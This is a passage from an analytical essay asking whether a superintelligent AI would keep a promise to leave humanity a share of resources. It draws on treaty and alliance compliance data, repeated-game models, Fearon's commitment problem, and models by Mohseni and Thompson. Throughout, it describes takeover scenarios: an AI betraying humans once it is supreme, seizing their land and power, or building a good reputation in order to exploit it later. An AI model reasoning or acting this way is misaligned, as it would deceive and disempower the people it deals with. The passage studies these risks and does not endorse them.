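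Downs and colleagues propose to control for difficulty by measuring a treaty's depth, how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits but increase the temptation to cheat. In their model of a tariff treaty, two states start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If most existing treaties are shallow, as Downs and colleagues believe, a high compliance rate is weak evidence that states would comply with a deep one.

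The treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) provides a direct test of this. States that accept its Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) uses data on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years, so they complied 74% of the time. Countries that had not accepted it were free of restrictions only 24% of the time.

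(The resemblance between this 74% and the 74.5% for alliances is a coincidence. One is a share of years and the other a share of wartime tests. If lapses under Article VIII were spread evenly at random, only about one signatory in twenty would get through a decade without any.)

Most of the change in behaviour came before countries signed Article VIII, so the gap of 50 percentage points between signatories and the rest doesn't show how powerful the article is. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. After von Stein controlled for other measurable differences, their behaviour during those four years was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. The IMF encouraged this sequence by urging governments to remove their restrictions before signing.

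To isolate the treaty's effect, Beth Simmons had already controlled for the country characteristics she could measure, and she still found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions. But some characteristics are hard to measure, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policies. Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to sign and the later behaviour together, so that an unobserved factor could affect both. In that analysis, the legal commitment itself did little to constrain signatories.

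The 74% rate can still be a good forecast for the next country to sign Article VIII if that country has also changed its practices beforehand. Signing indicates that a country is likely to comply, even if the treaty does little to make it comply. The rate would be a bad forecast for a country that signed without changing its practices first.

Humans cannot watch how the growing AI behaves with immense power for four years before offering it the deal, because the deal gives it that power. The AI's promise is also very deep. Without an agreement, an AI with no particular concern for people would have no reason to leave them anything, so humanity's entire share is a departure from what it would otherwise do.

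### Alliances that nobody attacks

Another selection effect may push the alliance rates in the opposite direction. A defence alliance is usually meant to prevent an attack. If it succeeds, there is no war, and the alliance is not counted. An aggressor who can tell which allies are reliable will choose victims whose allies are unlikely to fight.

A hypothetical example shows how much selective attacks could distort a compliance rate. Suppose there are 100 alliances, of which 80 would hold in a war and 20 would not. Aggressors attack members of 8 of the reliable alliances and 10 of the unreliable ones. Researchers then see 8 of the 18 tested alliances hold and report a compliance rate of 44%, even though 80% of all the alliances would hold in a war.

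Storm finds that wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944 but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003, even though the number of active alliances rose from 104 to 178. If the 14% rate applies to all the tested alliances in the later period, and states would have broken all the untested ones, the overall rate would be about 3%. If states would have honoured all the untested ones, it would be about 84%. The same calculation for the earlier period gives a range of 32% to 79%. Because these ranges overlap, the overall reliability of alliances may not have fallen after 1945, even though measured reliability fell sharply.

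Storm suspects the truth is towards the upper end, since the untested alliances include NATO. There is some evidence for this. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, a study of militarized disputes started against members of defensive alliances, found that less reliable alliances were worse at deterring disputes.

But the same study found that those disputes were less likely to escalate, perhaps because states that doubt their allies prefer to give way. This complicates Storm's argument, because the post-war data include only wars with at least 500 battle deaths within twelve months. If a state with an unreliable ally backs down, the alliance is not counted, just as a reliable alliance that deters an attack is not counted. The measured rate is probably still too low, but nobody knows by how much.

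Because states tend to choose easy treaties, compliance rates overestimate how often they would keep harder promises. Deterrence has the opposite effect for alliances, making the rates underestimate how reliable they are in general. These two selection effects do not simply cancel out, and the first is more serious for the growing AI because its promise is much harder to keep than most treaties. The second would justify starting from a somewhat higher rate for alliances before adjusting for difficulty. Deterrence has no further bearing on the bargain, because the AI's promise comes due whether or not anyone attacks.

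### Which record is closest to the growing AI

The Article VIII record is the least useful of these because its signatories had mostly given up the forbidden behaviour before signing, they had to keep the promise every year, and the IMF consulted with them annually.

Wartime alliances are closer to the bargain with the growing AI. A state may have to do nothing for decades, then have to make great sacrifices to keep its word when its partner is too busy fighting for survival to punish a breach. Still, an ally often has its own reasons to want its partner to survive, and the danger comes from a third state rather than, as with the AI, from the party that made the promise.

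For that reason, a promise not to attack is a better comparison than a promise to help. The 74.5% compliance rate found by Leeds and colleagues combines the two. One case on Storm's list is roughly comparable. In 1956, the Soviet Union sent its army into Hungary, a much weaker state that it had promised by treaty not to attack. Hungary's other allies, in the Warsaw Pact and through a separate treaty with Romania, did not defend it. The episode counts as three violations. But Hungary had not made the Soviet Union powerful in return for the Soviet promise, as humans would have done for the AI.

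Colonial powers broke many of their treaties with the peoples they displaced. Those treaties may be a closer match to a superintelligent AI's agreements with humans, but these data sets cover only agreements between independent states.

The most relevant cases in the alliance data would be promises of restraint by major powers that had since grown much stronger. Leeds's results suggest that these promises fail more often than average. Calculating an exact failure rate would require sorting about a hundred wartime tests by the kind of promise, the rank of the state that made it and the change in that state's power. Few of the groups would contain more than ten cases, and in a group of ten, one reclassification like that of New Zealand in Korea would change the rate by 10 percentage points.

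## Repeated play and the value of future dealings

The alliance records give no usable rate for the growing AI, but game theory can instead show when a self-interested party gains more by keeping a promise than by breaking it. This depends on how much the party cares about the future and how much its partner can add to it.

### The condition for cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets T, the largest payoff, and the partner gets the smallest. Both get R if they both cooperate and a smaller payoff, P, if they both cheat. Each player gets more by cheating, whatever the other does, so in a single round two self-interested players both cheat and get P, although they would both have gotten R by cooperating.

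Repeated play can change this. The harshest response to cheating is a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player cheats once, then never cooperate again. Let δ be the discount factor, so that a player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. Against grim trigger, cooperating forever is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who cheats gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

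T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when R / (1 − δ) is at least as large as T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

*Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The threshold is then 2/4, or 0.5, so a player cooperates if the next round matters at least half as much as this one. If the partner adds very little, so that R is only 1.1, the threshold rises to 3.9/4, or 0.975.

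The discount factor can also include the chance that there will be another round. A perfectly patient player who thinks each round has a 50% chance of leading to another expects two rounds in total. At 97.5%, the player expects 40. A partner who adds only a tenth of a point per round must therefore offer the prospect of a very long relationship.

If a player gives up more by cooperating than it gets back, R is smaller than P. At R = 0.9 the threshold is 1.025, and since no discount factor exceeds 1, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. The growing AI would be in roughly this position when humanity's share came due, because humans would have nothing left to offer in return.

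### Why states comply often but not always

States rarely punish each other as harshly as grim trigger requires. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) find few if any cases in which a state answered a violation by ending the treaty and refusing ever to sign a similar one. Milder punishment deters only more patient players. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threat of two rounds without cooperation deters a player only if δ is at least 0.62, and the threat of one round deters nobody who is even slightly impatient.

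One explanation for mild punishment is that both sides would eventually rather go back to cooperating, which makes a threat never to forgive hard to believe. Downs and Jones prefer the explanation that complying with a treaty is harder at some times than at others, and each government knows that it may one day be the one in difficulty. For example, many governments did not want strict enforcement of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade because they expected that high unemployment would sometimes make tariffs hard to resist. They were better off with an agreement they could occasionally break and face only a moderate penalty.

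In the formula, this means T varies from round to round. Suppose a state has a discount factor of 0.8 and faces grim trigger, and any jump in temptation is a one-off. If R is 3, the state keeps its word until T exceeds 11. If R is 1.1, it cheats as soon as T exceeds 1.5. Its compliance rate is the share of occasions when temptation stays below the limit, and that limit falls steeply as the partner becomes less useful. Downs and Jones similarly expect states to break low-value agreements more often than high-value ones. So an AI with the same patience and temptations as a state could still have a much lower compliance rate because it had less to gain from its partner.

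### The last round

All of this assumes there might always be another round. *Backward-Induction Arguments*, a philosophy paper that Cambridge University Press posted online in 2022, describes what happens if perfectly rational players know exactly how many rounds they will play. If there are ten, both players cheat in the tenth because neither has any future cooperation to lose. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the players never cooperate.

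Critics object that players who had somehow cooperated for eight rounds might reasonably expect more cooperation. The paper restores the argument for ideal players but stresses that it has limited implications for imperfect ones. Some early evidence is consistent with that limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1951 in which people did not play as the argument predicts, whether or not they had been tutored. A superintelligence would presumably be closer to the ideal player than Raiffa's subjects were, but its human partners would not be.

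The usual remedy is to leave the number of rounds uncertain, as it generally is in real life. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, but they add that sometimes "it is pretty obvious that the game is over", by which they mean that one party has become powerful enough to betray the other with no realistic chance of retaliation. Their main example is the European powers that drove Native Americans off land they had guaranteed by treaty. They also mention the East India Company, which backed Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, to become ruler of Bengal and soon effectively ruled it itself. In their view, a superintelligent AI would likewise be playing its last round with humanity.

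Yudkowsky and Soares also note that some European factions mostly kept their deals with Native Americans and that many rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously. They attribute this to emotions that evolution gave humans and to cultures that prize honour, and they do not expect an AI to share either in a form that would help.

The two sides can go on interacting after one becomes supreme, so supremacy is not literally a last round. Europeans and Native Americans went on living on the same continent, and an AI might go on living alongside humans. But the weaker party can no longer make later rounds any better or worse for the stronger one, which in the formula means that R falls to P or below. If humans still had something the AI wanted, R would stay above P, and a patient enough AI would have reason to keep cooperating however strong it had become.

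A foreseeable end to cooperation can also do damage well before it arrives. Humans who expect betrayal once the AI is supreme have good reason not to let it grow, and an AI that expects them to stop it has less reason to cooperate in the meantime. (Two superintelligences might avoid this by inspecting each other's decision procedures, but humans cannot yet do that with an AI.)

### Many small trades instead of one large promise

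Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a way to keep humans useful to AIs. Peter Salib is a law professor and Simon Goldstein a philosopher, and they begin with a one-shot conflict between humans and AIs whose goals differ. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
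| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes them towards attacking because it makes an AI its developer's property. The developer can delete the AI or take whatever it earns, so the AI has little to lose by fighting.

In their view, a promise not to attack would not solve the problem, because no court could enforce it. If the AI broke the promise by destroying or disempowering humanity, no working courts would remain, and perhaps nobody to bring a case. The growing AI's promise to share the universe could not be enforced either.

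Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time, then another vaccine for some more. Without a court, each trade would be a small prisoner's dilemma in which a party earns 5 by cheating a partner who performs, 3 if both perform and 1 if both cheat. If a court can make whoever breaks the contract pay damages, cheating earns only 2, so both sides do better by performing. These trades are small enough for ordinary courts to handle. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack.

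The result depends on several assumptions. Salib and Goldstein say that the number of trades must have no fixed end. They also leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean more rounds before trade came out ahead. But with discounting, even an endless series of trades has a finite value, 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994 per trade. How demanding that is depends on how often the parties trade. If they trade daily, the yearly discount factor need only be about 0.80, which requires less patience than most investors have. If they trade once a year, it must be above 0.9994.

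A more serious problem is the model's assumption that an attack brings 5,000 in total, whenever it happens. An AI that made 10,000 trades and then attacked would end up with 5,000, as though it had lost the 30,000 it had already earned. A real attacker would presumably keep its earnings and go on using whatever it seized. If conquest brings 5,000 at once and 2 in every later round, trade, at 3 per round, takes 5,000 rounds to catch up. If conquest brings 3 or more per round, trade never catches up, however patient the AI is, because a patient AI values future income from conquest as much as future income from trade.

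Trade can also fail even when both sides would be better off trading. Salib and Goldstein point out that their game has two stable outcomes, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. They suggest granting AIs the rights early, while they are still weak. Humans could exploit weak AIs, so giving up that advantage by granting them rights would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

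Above all, humans must continue to have something worth buying. An AI might trade for humans' existing resources, but once it had acquired them, further trade would depend on human labour. AIs may eventually do every job better than people, but Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could still be worth buying because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still gains by hiring the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI could hire people to maintain its servers if its computing power was worth more on other work.

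This works if the AI is short of something that people don't need. An AI that lacks specialised chips can offer humans energy or medicine in exchange for their help. An AI that lacks energy would do better to take the energy that keeps humans alive, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. The same problem arises with other resources. Suppose a worker saves the AI 10 units a day but lives on land and power that would be worth 30 units a day to it. The AI gains more by hiring the worker than by ignoring them, but it gains most by taking the land and power, unless it would lose too much in doing so.

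Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, neither side could replace the other with copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein agree that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to trade, and they limit their proposal to AIs that would lose a lot from conflict and benefit from trade. They think these could include some AIs far more capable than humans. For the growing AI, their model is more persuasive about the years before it can safely do without people than about the years after.

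### Whether a reputation could replace the partner's value

Even a useless partner may be worth treating well if others are watching. Let V be the amount a cheater loses in each later round because third parties trust it less. The condition for cooperation becomes

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P + V)

With R at 1.1, a V of 2 lowers the threshold from 0.975 to 0.65. Reputation can sustain cooperation even with a partner who is a net burden, as long as V is larger than P − R, the loss per round from cooperating with that partner. So an AI with no further use for humans might still keep its promise to them if it had enough to lose by damaging its reputation with others.

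Many scholars of international relations have assumed that a state has a single reputation, so breaking any promise damages its standing everywhere. Downs and Jones doubt this, because states comply much more in some areas than in others and their partners would be foolish to ignore the difference. The United States, for instance, had fallen behind on its United Nations dues but paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organisation looked at the record that affected them.

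Downs and Jones conclude that a breach should lower trust only in agreements whose burdens can change in similar ways and that the offender values no more than the one it broke. A state therefore loses little by betraying weak partners. When Haitian security forces turned back American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American policy maker reportedly called it a blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones think it would never have occurred to German officials to worry, since they knew that the United States valued Germany far more than Haiti. A small state in Haiti's position would have had reason to worry, but losing its trust would have harmed the United States much less.

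Downs and Jones expect new states to guard their reputations more carefully, because others have little to judge them by and tend to test them on modest agreements first. A newly created AI would be in a similar position. That could make it scrupulous at the start, but its early record would not be a good guide to its later behaviour. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player builds a good reputation while the stakes are low in order to exploit it when they are high.

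Observers may not disapprove of a broken promise. *What Allies Want* (Henry 2020) examines the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, which appears in the alliance data as a broken American promise. American leaders feared that failing to defend some small islands held by Taiwan would destroy their other alliances in Asia. But five allies, including Britain and Japan, wanted the United States to press Taiwan to withdraw, because they were afraid of being dragged into a war. South Korea and the Philippines wanted it to stand firm, and the considerable support it did give Taiwan did not reassure them. Henry concludes that allies care much less about loyalty for its own sake than about evidence that a state's interests match their own.

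Neither work discusses AI, but both suggest questions about an AI's audience. If an AI broke an agreement with one group of humans, the most alarmed observers would be other groups of humans, who could expect the same treatment. But an AI that had no further use for the first group would probably have no use for the others, so their alarm would add little to V.

Other AIs of similar strength could make V large. But if Downs and Jones are right, those AIs would learn little about how the AI treats valuable partners from how it treats helpless humans. If Henry is right, their reaction to a breach would depend on their interests. An AI that hoped to get part of humanity's share might welcome the breach, while one that needed humans or wanted them to survive would object.

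The most useful audience for humanity would be other AIs that expected to become weak themselves, perhaps because a rival was improving faster. They would have good reason to care how a stronger AI treats those who can no longer retaliate. They would also need enough combined power that losing their trust would hurt the stronger AI. If the AI that made the promise had no rivals left, V would be zero.

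### Patience and need

A government that expects to lose the next election may care little about benefits that arrive ten years later. An AI does not age or stand for election, so it could have a much higher discount factor. Suppose a state's discount factor is 0.9 and an AI's is 0.99, and each deals with a partner for whom R is 1.1. The threshold for keeping a promise is then 0.975, so the AI keeps its promise and the state does not. If R falls to 0.9 and nobody else is watching, both break their promises, even if the AI's discount factor rises to 0.9999.

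A patient AI could therefore be more reliable than a state while it still gained something from its partner, but less reliable than most states once it gained nothing. States rarely stop needing all their partners at once, so their compliance rates mostly describe parties that still had some use for each other.

An AI may not be patient at first, either. If it expects its developer to replace it within a year with a model that has different goals, it has few future dealings to protect. It can count on a long future only once nobody can replace it, and by then it may no longer need anyone's cooperation.

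## Enforcement and the size of the capability gap

An AI that has nothing more to gain from humans might still keep a promise to them if the penalty for breaking it were severe enough. States face such penalties even though no world government exists to impose them. But the severity depends on how strong the wronged party and its allies are compared with the offender.

### How states punish a breach

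A wronged state can retaliate, stop supplying something the offender needs, or call on other states for help. If a country breaks a promise to keep its tariffs low, its trading partners can raise their own tariffs on its exports. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and overran it within about two days. Kuwait could not have driven the Iraqi army out alone, but a coalition led by the United States did so early the next year.

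Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models what becomes of such leverage when one side is an AI. Humans and the AI bargain over resources, and the AI's output can suffer if they fail to agree, partly because it depends on what humans supply and partly because humans can damage it. An AI that cares nothing for humans will leave them better off than they were before AI only if

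share of resources humans need < dependence on humans + damage humans can do

Both terms on the right are fractions of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help.

Suppose humans need 5% of all resources. If the AI would lose 20% of its output without human help and humans could destroy another 10%, their leverage is 30%, well above the 5% they need. If the AI then becomes 1,000 times more productive and stops needing human help, the same damage would be 0.01% of its output, far below 5%. AI would probably also make resources more useful to humans, so they might need less than 5%. Mohseni allows for this, but the damage humans can do must still exceed whatever share they need. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable, but does not prove it.

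Retaliation may be difficult even against an AI of similar strength. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that retaliating in kind requires some symmetry between the two sides. States at war sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory that humans could spare in return.

Withdrawing benefits can enforce an agreement only while those benefits matter to the other party. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules, most of which the United States lost once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. If every horse had refused to work in 1900, American farms would have come to a halt, but by 1960 the refusal would have disrupted few of them. Competition between AIs for human help would not solve this. In Mohseni's model, competing AIs bid up the price of human help to what it is worth to them, which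 falls to zero once they can do without it.

A coalition can outmatch an offender that is stronger than any one of its members, as when five states each have a third of the offender's strength. Humans can benefit from this only until an AI is stronger than all of them combined. After that, any useful new ally would have to be another AI. Humans may also fail to unite before then. Mohseni finds that if several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A group that controls the whole supply, such as the makers of advanced chips, would keep its leverage but might not use it to benefit everyone else.

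### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

A coming shift in power can wreck an agreement even if both sides understand each other's motives perfectly, as Fearon shows in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his model, a rising state proposes each year how to divide something worth 1 a year, and a declining state accepts the proposal or goes to war. War costs the declining state c, and the winner keeps everything from then on. The rising state would win with probability p₁ this year and with a higher probability, p₂, in every later year. If δ is the discount factor, the declining state attacks at once whenever

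δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose that an AI has a 20% chance of defeating humanity this year and an 80% chance from next year on, that the discount factor δ is 0.9, and that fighting would reduce humans' payoff by 1. From next year, the AI can demand 90% of everything, because humans would do no better by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 to humans, even if the AI lets them have everything this year, compared with 7 for fighting now.

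Both sides would do better than this if humans kept 75% forever and the AI took 25%. That deal would be worth 7.5 to humans and 2.5 to the AI, which could expect no more than 2 from a war. But humans foresee that the AI will be able to get 90% next year and that nobody can make it settle for 25%, so they attack.

Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a war attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects an attack later. So humans could have good reason to reject the AI's promise even if they were sure it would never start a war.

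The problem is worse when the thing being divided is a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid. In the bargain with the growing AI, humans create the power shift themselves.

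Goldstein applies Fearon's argument to AI and expects large shifts in the balance of power because more data and computing power make AI systems predictably better, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI systems can help improve their successors. Abrupt change is especially dangerous because it leaves no time to adjust. Fearon notes that two states can avoid war over strategic territory if they can keep trading pieces of it that are too small to change either side's chances of winning by much. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise of this kind over whether an AI may improve itself or whether humans keep an off-switch, and recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities. A cap would make promises easier to believe, but it would also rule out the bargain with the growing AI.

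States that use AI could face the same problem with each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could agree now that whichever first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of controlling everything. But once one of them has won the race to superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share. If this is right, states' past compliance may be a poor guide even to how a state that controls a superintelligence would behave.

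Goldstein limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little danger, and at the other extreme, strategic models "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the disparity grows. In Fearon's model, the room for bargaining can disappear quickly. If an AI had a 99.9% chance of winning a war and would lose 0.01% of everything at stake by fighting it, the AI would accept no less than 99.89%, leaving humans at most 0.11%. Goldstein's analysis is therefore much more relevant to whether humans and a growing AI could reach an agreement than to whether the AI would keep it.

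### Four cases with a much stronger AI

Thompson uses economics to study AIs that may be too strong to punish. In his model, the AI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc, which humans own, and can either buy or steal it. Humans are weaker in each successive version of the model.

**Humans can punish the AI.** If it steals the zinc, they can take the zinc back and fine the AI, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access. They will do this only if punishing the theft leaves them better off than tolerating it. When it does, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead of stealing it. Small thefts may still go unpunished, as they do among humans. This version is the closest to ordinary relations between states because it assumes the AI cannot evade or reverse the punishment.

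**Humans can move to a rival AI.** The local AI is now too strong to punish, but others of equal strength control neighbouring areas. It can steal everything, which brings it S once, or skim a smaller amount, T, in every period. If it steals everything, humans move some of their production to a rival's area, and the local AI gets only s from then on. It prefers to skim if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 2, δ must be at least 0.75. Humans still lose zinc in every period, because the AI gains more by skimming than by buying. The protection depends on humans being able to leave, the AIs not colluding, and the rival taking less than the local AI would.

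**One patient AI rules alone.** Humans have nowhere else to go. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a dictator with a secure hold on a country gains by leaving people enough to stay productive. The condition is the same, except that T is now a regular tax and s is the income left once people who have lost everything stop producing much. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough for this because it does not age. He concedes that enslavement also fits this case, with the AI feeding and educating its slaves as far as that raises their output.

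In this version, Thompson also suggests that a supreme AI might bind itself to a fixed tax or a limit on its share, because people will produce more if they expect to keep some of what they make. This is the nearest thing to a promise by such an AI, which would have a reason to keep it only as long as it wanted what people produced.

**Humans withhold future output.** If the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, it has no continuing stake in human prosperity. Humans then produce just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI values zinc enough, it pays in advance for more. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Let E be the value to the AI of buying zinc, I the value of ignoring humans and doing something else, and β the AI's discount factor between payment and delivery. The AI pays in advance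 if β is at least I/E. If E is 4 and I is 3, β must be at least 0.75.

In that last exchange, the AI performs first and the humans deliver later, because the AI could otherwise seize what they have. In the growing AI's bargain, the humans perform first and the AI performs later. By then, humans can't offer it future output as an incentive unless it still needs their work.

The results for the patient ruler and for withheld output both fail if the AI can replace humans. A patient ruler holds back because looting would reduce its later income. But if an AI ruler seizes the mines and power stations and runs them with its own machines, it might earn 6 in every later period instead of 2. Looting would then bring 10 at once and 6 in each later period, while taxing would bring only 4 in each period, so looting would be better however patient the AI is. Withholding output fails too, because an AI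 that can produce zinc more cheaply by itself has no reason to pay humans in advance.

Both results also fail if the AI wants the resources people need to live. Land, sunlight and ore already exist, so Thompson's argument that an AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced yet does not apply to them. Humans cannot make their land worthless to an AI by refusing to work on it.

Thompson's reply rests largely on comparative advantage. As with hired workers, this helps people only if their output is worth more to the AI than the resources that sustain them. He thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal but might harm humans through pollution or other side effects. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them.

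Mohseni accepts that an AI could leave humans alone if it could get everything it wants elsewhere. Its wants would have to be limited or not overlap with what humans have. Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is impatient. Impatience is not necessary if the AI can replace humans.

### What colonial history can show

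These models show when a strong party would gain by exploiting a weak one, but not how often strong parties do so. Colonial history offers some evidence, including the broken treaties and the takeover of Bengal that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*. They doubt that concern for reputation restrained the European powers much, since other states already did not fully trust those powers. They accept, though, that some European factions mostly kept their deals.

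The American treaties fit Fearon's account of rising powers quite well. According to Plains Humanities, a reference work on the Great Plains, the colonizing powers originally made treaties because they were not strong enough to defeat the tribes. After 1812, the population balance shifted towards the settlers, and treaties became a way to acquire land, often through fraud and duress. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, likewise links the treaties to the difference in power, and notes that the United States did not always deliver what it promised. The growing gap in power therefore affected the terms of new treaties as well as compliance with old ones. A count of broken promises would miss the harm done by an unfair treaty that both sides fully carried out.

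*Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how American soldiers under Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to tribes, but more settlers arrived. The tribes also resisted the breaches themselves. By 1786, ten nations and confederacies, including the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee and Shawnee, had allied as the United Indian Nations. Tribes north of the Ohio River defeated American armies in 1790 and 1791, including one led by Harmar, before losing the decisive battle in 1794. A coalition could do serious damage while the capability gap was moderate, but it could not stop the gap from growing.

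In 1871, Congress stopped making treaties with tribes. American Indian magazine's *1871* reports that Congress agreed to honour about 368 treaties ratified between 1778 and 1868, but would no longer recognize any tribe as an independent nation. The treaty record therefore ends just as the capability gap was becoming overwhelming. This may be a general problem with treaty data, because a party strong enough to do as it likes has little reason to sign anything.

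Some historical cases are closer to the growing AI's bargain, because the weaker party gave something up first. In 1532, the Spanish conquistador Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who paid a huge ransom in gold and silver for his freedom. The Spaniards executed him anyway the next year. Rulers have also armed outsiders who later displaced them. Egypt's sultans built an army of slave soldiers, the Mamluks, who seized the country in 1250. Other armed outsiders have stayed loyal. The Swiss Guard has protected the popes, with some interruptions, since 1506.

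These examples show that people have broken solemn promises after gaining power, including promises to those who helped them gain it, but they do not show how often this happens. Someone who searches history for betrayals can find many whether strong parties betray weak ones 10% or 90% of the time. The American treaties would be a better source, because someone could go through all 368 and count how many were broken. If the cases were independent, the sampling error would be less than 3 percentage points. But they are not really independent, because one government made all the promises and the same demand for land from settlers put pressure on many of them.

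Even a reliable count would cover only treaties between humans. The settlers had a strong motive to break treaties because they wanted the farmland the tribes lived on, and an AI might want something else. But some Americans objected to the removals on moral grounds, and an AI might have no such scruples. The difference in power was also small compared with the one between humanity and a superintelligence, since the tribes could still win battles.

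### Three curves that fit the same data

Using these records to predict a superintelligence's behaviour means assuming that a pattern continues beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Among states, compliance seems to fall as power grows, since major powers broke their alliance commitments more often than other states did. Predictions for much larger capability gaps depend on which pattern one assumes.

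It also depends on how one measures the gap. Comparing the power of the party that made the promise with the combined power of everyone who would help punish a breach is more useful than comparing the two parties alone. Treaties between very unequal parties are common, and the American economy is hundreds of thousands of times the size of Tuvalu's. But if the United States seized Tuvalu, other countries would object and some might retaliate. No state has ever outmatched the rest of the world put together, whereas the growing AI eventually would.

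Let r be this ratio, and suppose that the available data run from r = 1 to r = 100. Suppose also that the compliance rate is 80% between equals and falls by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in r, reaching 60% at the edge of the data. These numbers are invented, as are the curves that follow. The simplest curve continues the decline at the same pace:

C = 80 − 10 log₁₀ r

Two others blend this line with a different final rate, L:

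C = (1 − w)(80 − 10 log₁₀ r) + wL, where w = r² / (r² + 10⁸)

The weight w is almost zero throughout the data, reaches one half at r = 10,000 and is close to 1 beyond 100,000. Setting L to 0 makes predicted compliance collapse suddenly, as might happen if promises depended on the threat of punishment and nobody could punish the stronger party any longer. Setting L to 95 makes it recover, as might happen if the stronger party became so rich that it gave up almost nothing by keeping its promise.

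| Power ratio | Steady decline | Sudden collapse | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 100 (edge of the data) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 20% | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 0% | 95% |

At a capability ratio of 100, the highest and lowest curves differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Telling them apart would take more than 20 million treaties between parties that unequal, but only about 30,000 treaties of any kind are in effect. At a ratio of a million, the same curves differ by 95 percentage points.

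Choosing between the curves therefore requires a theory of why the stronger party complies. Mohseni's model supports the curve in which compliance collapses if the AI does not care about humans, because human leverage eventually falls below the share they need. Thompson's patient ruler would behave better, but only while human output was worth having.

Compliance would not necessarily recover just because an AI had little to lose by keeping its promises. Whether an AI would bother to keep such promises is disputed, and Mohseni argues that having little to lose does not by itself give an indifferent AI a reason to comply. The stakes can also rise. The United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota in 1868, when few settlers wanted them. An expedition found gold there in 1874, and in 1877 the Lakota surrendered the hills, a case that Plains Humanities lists among those marked by fraud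 and duress. An AI could likewise discover a new use for whatever it had promised to leave to humanity.

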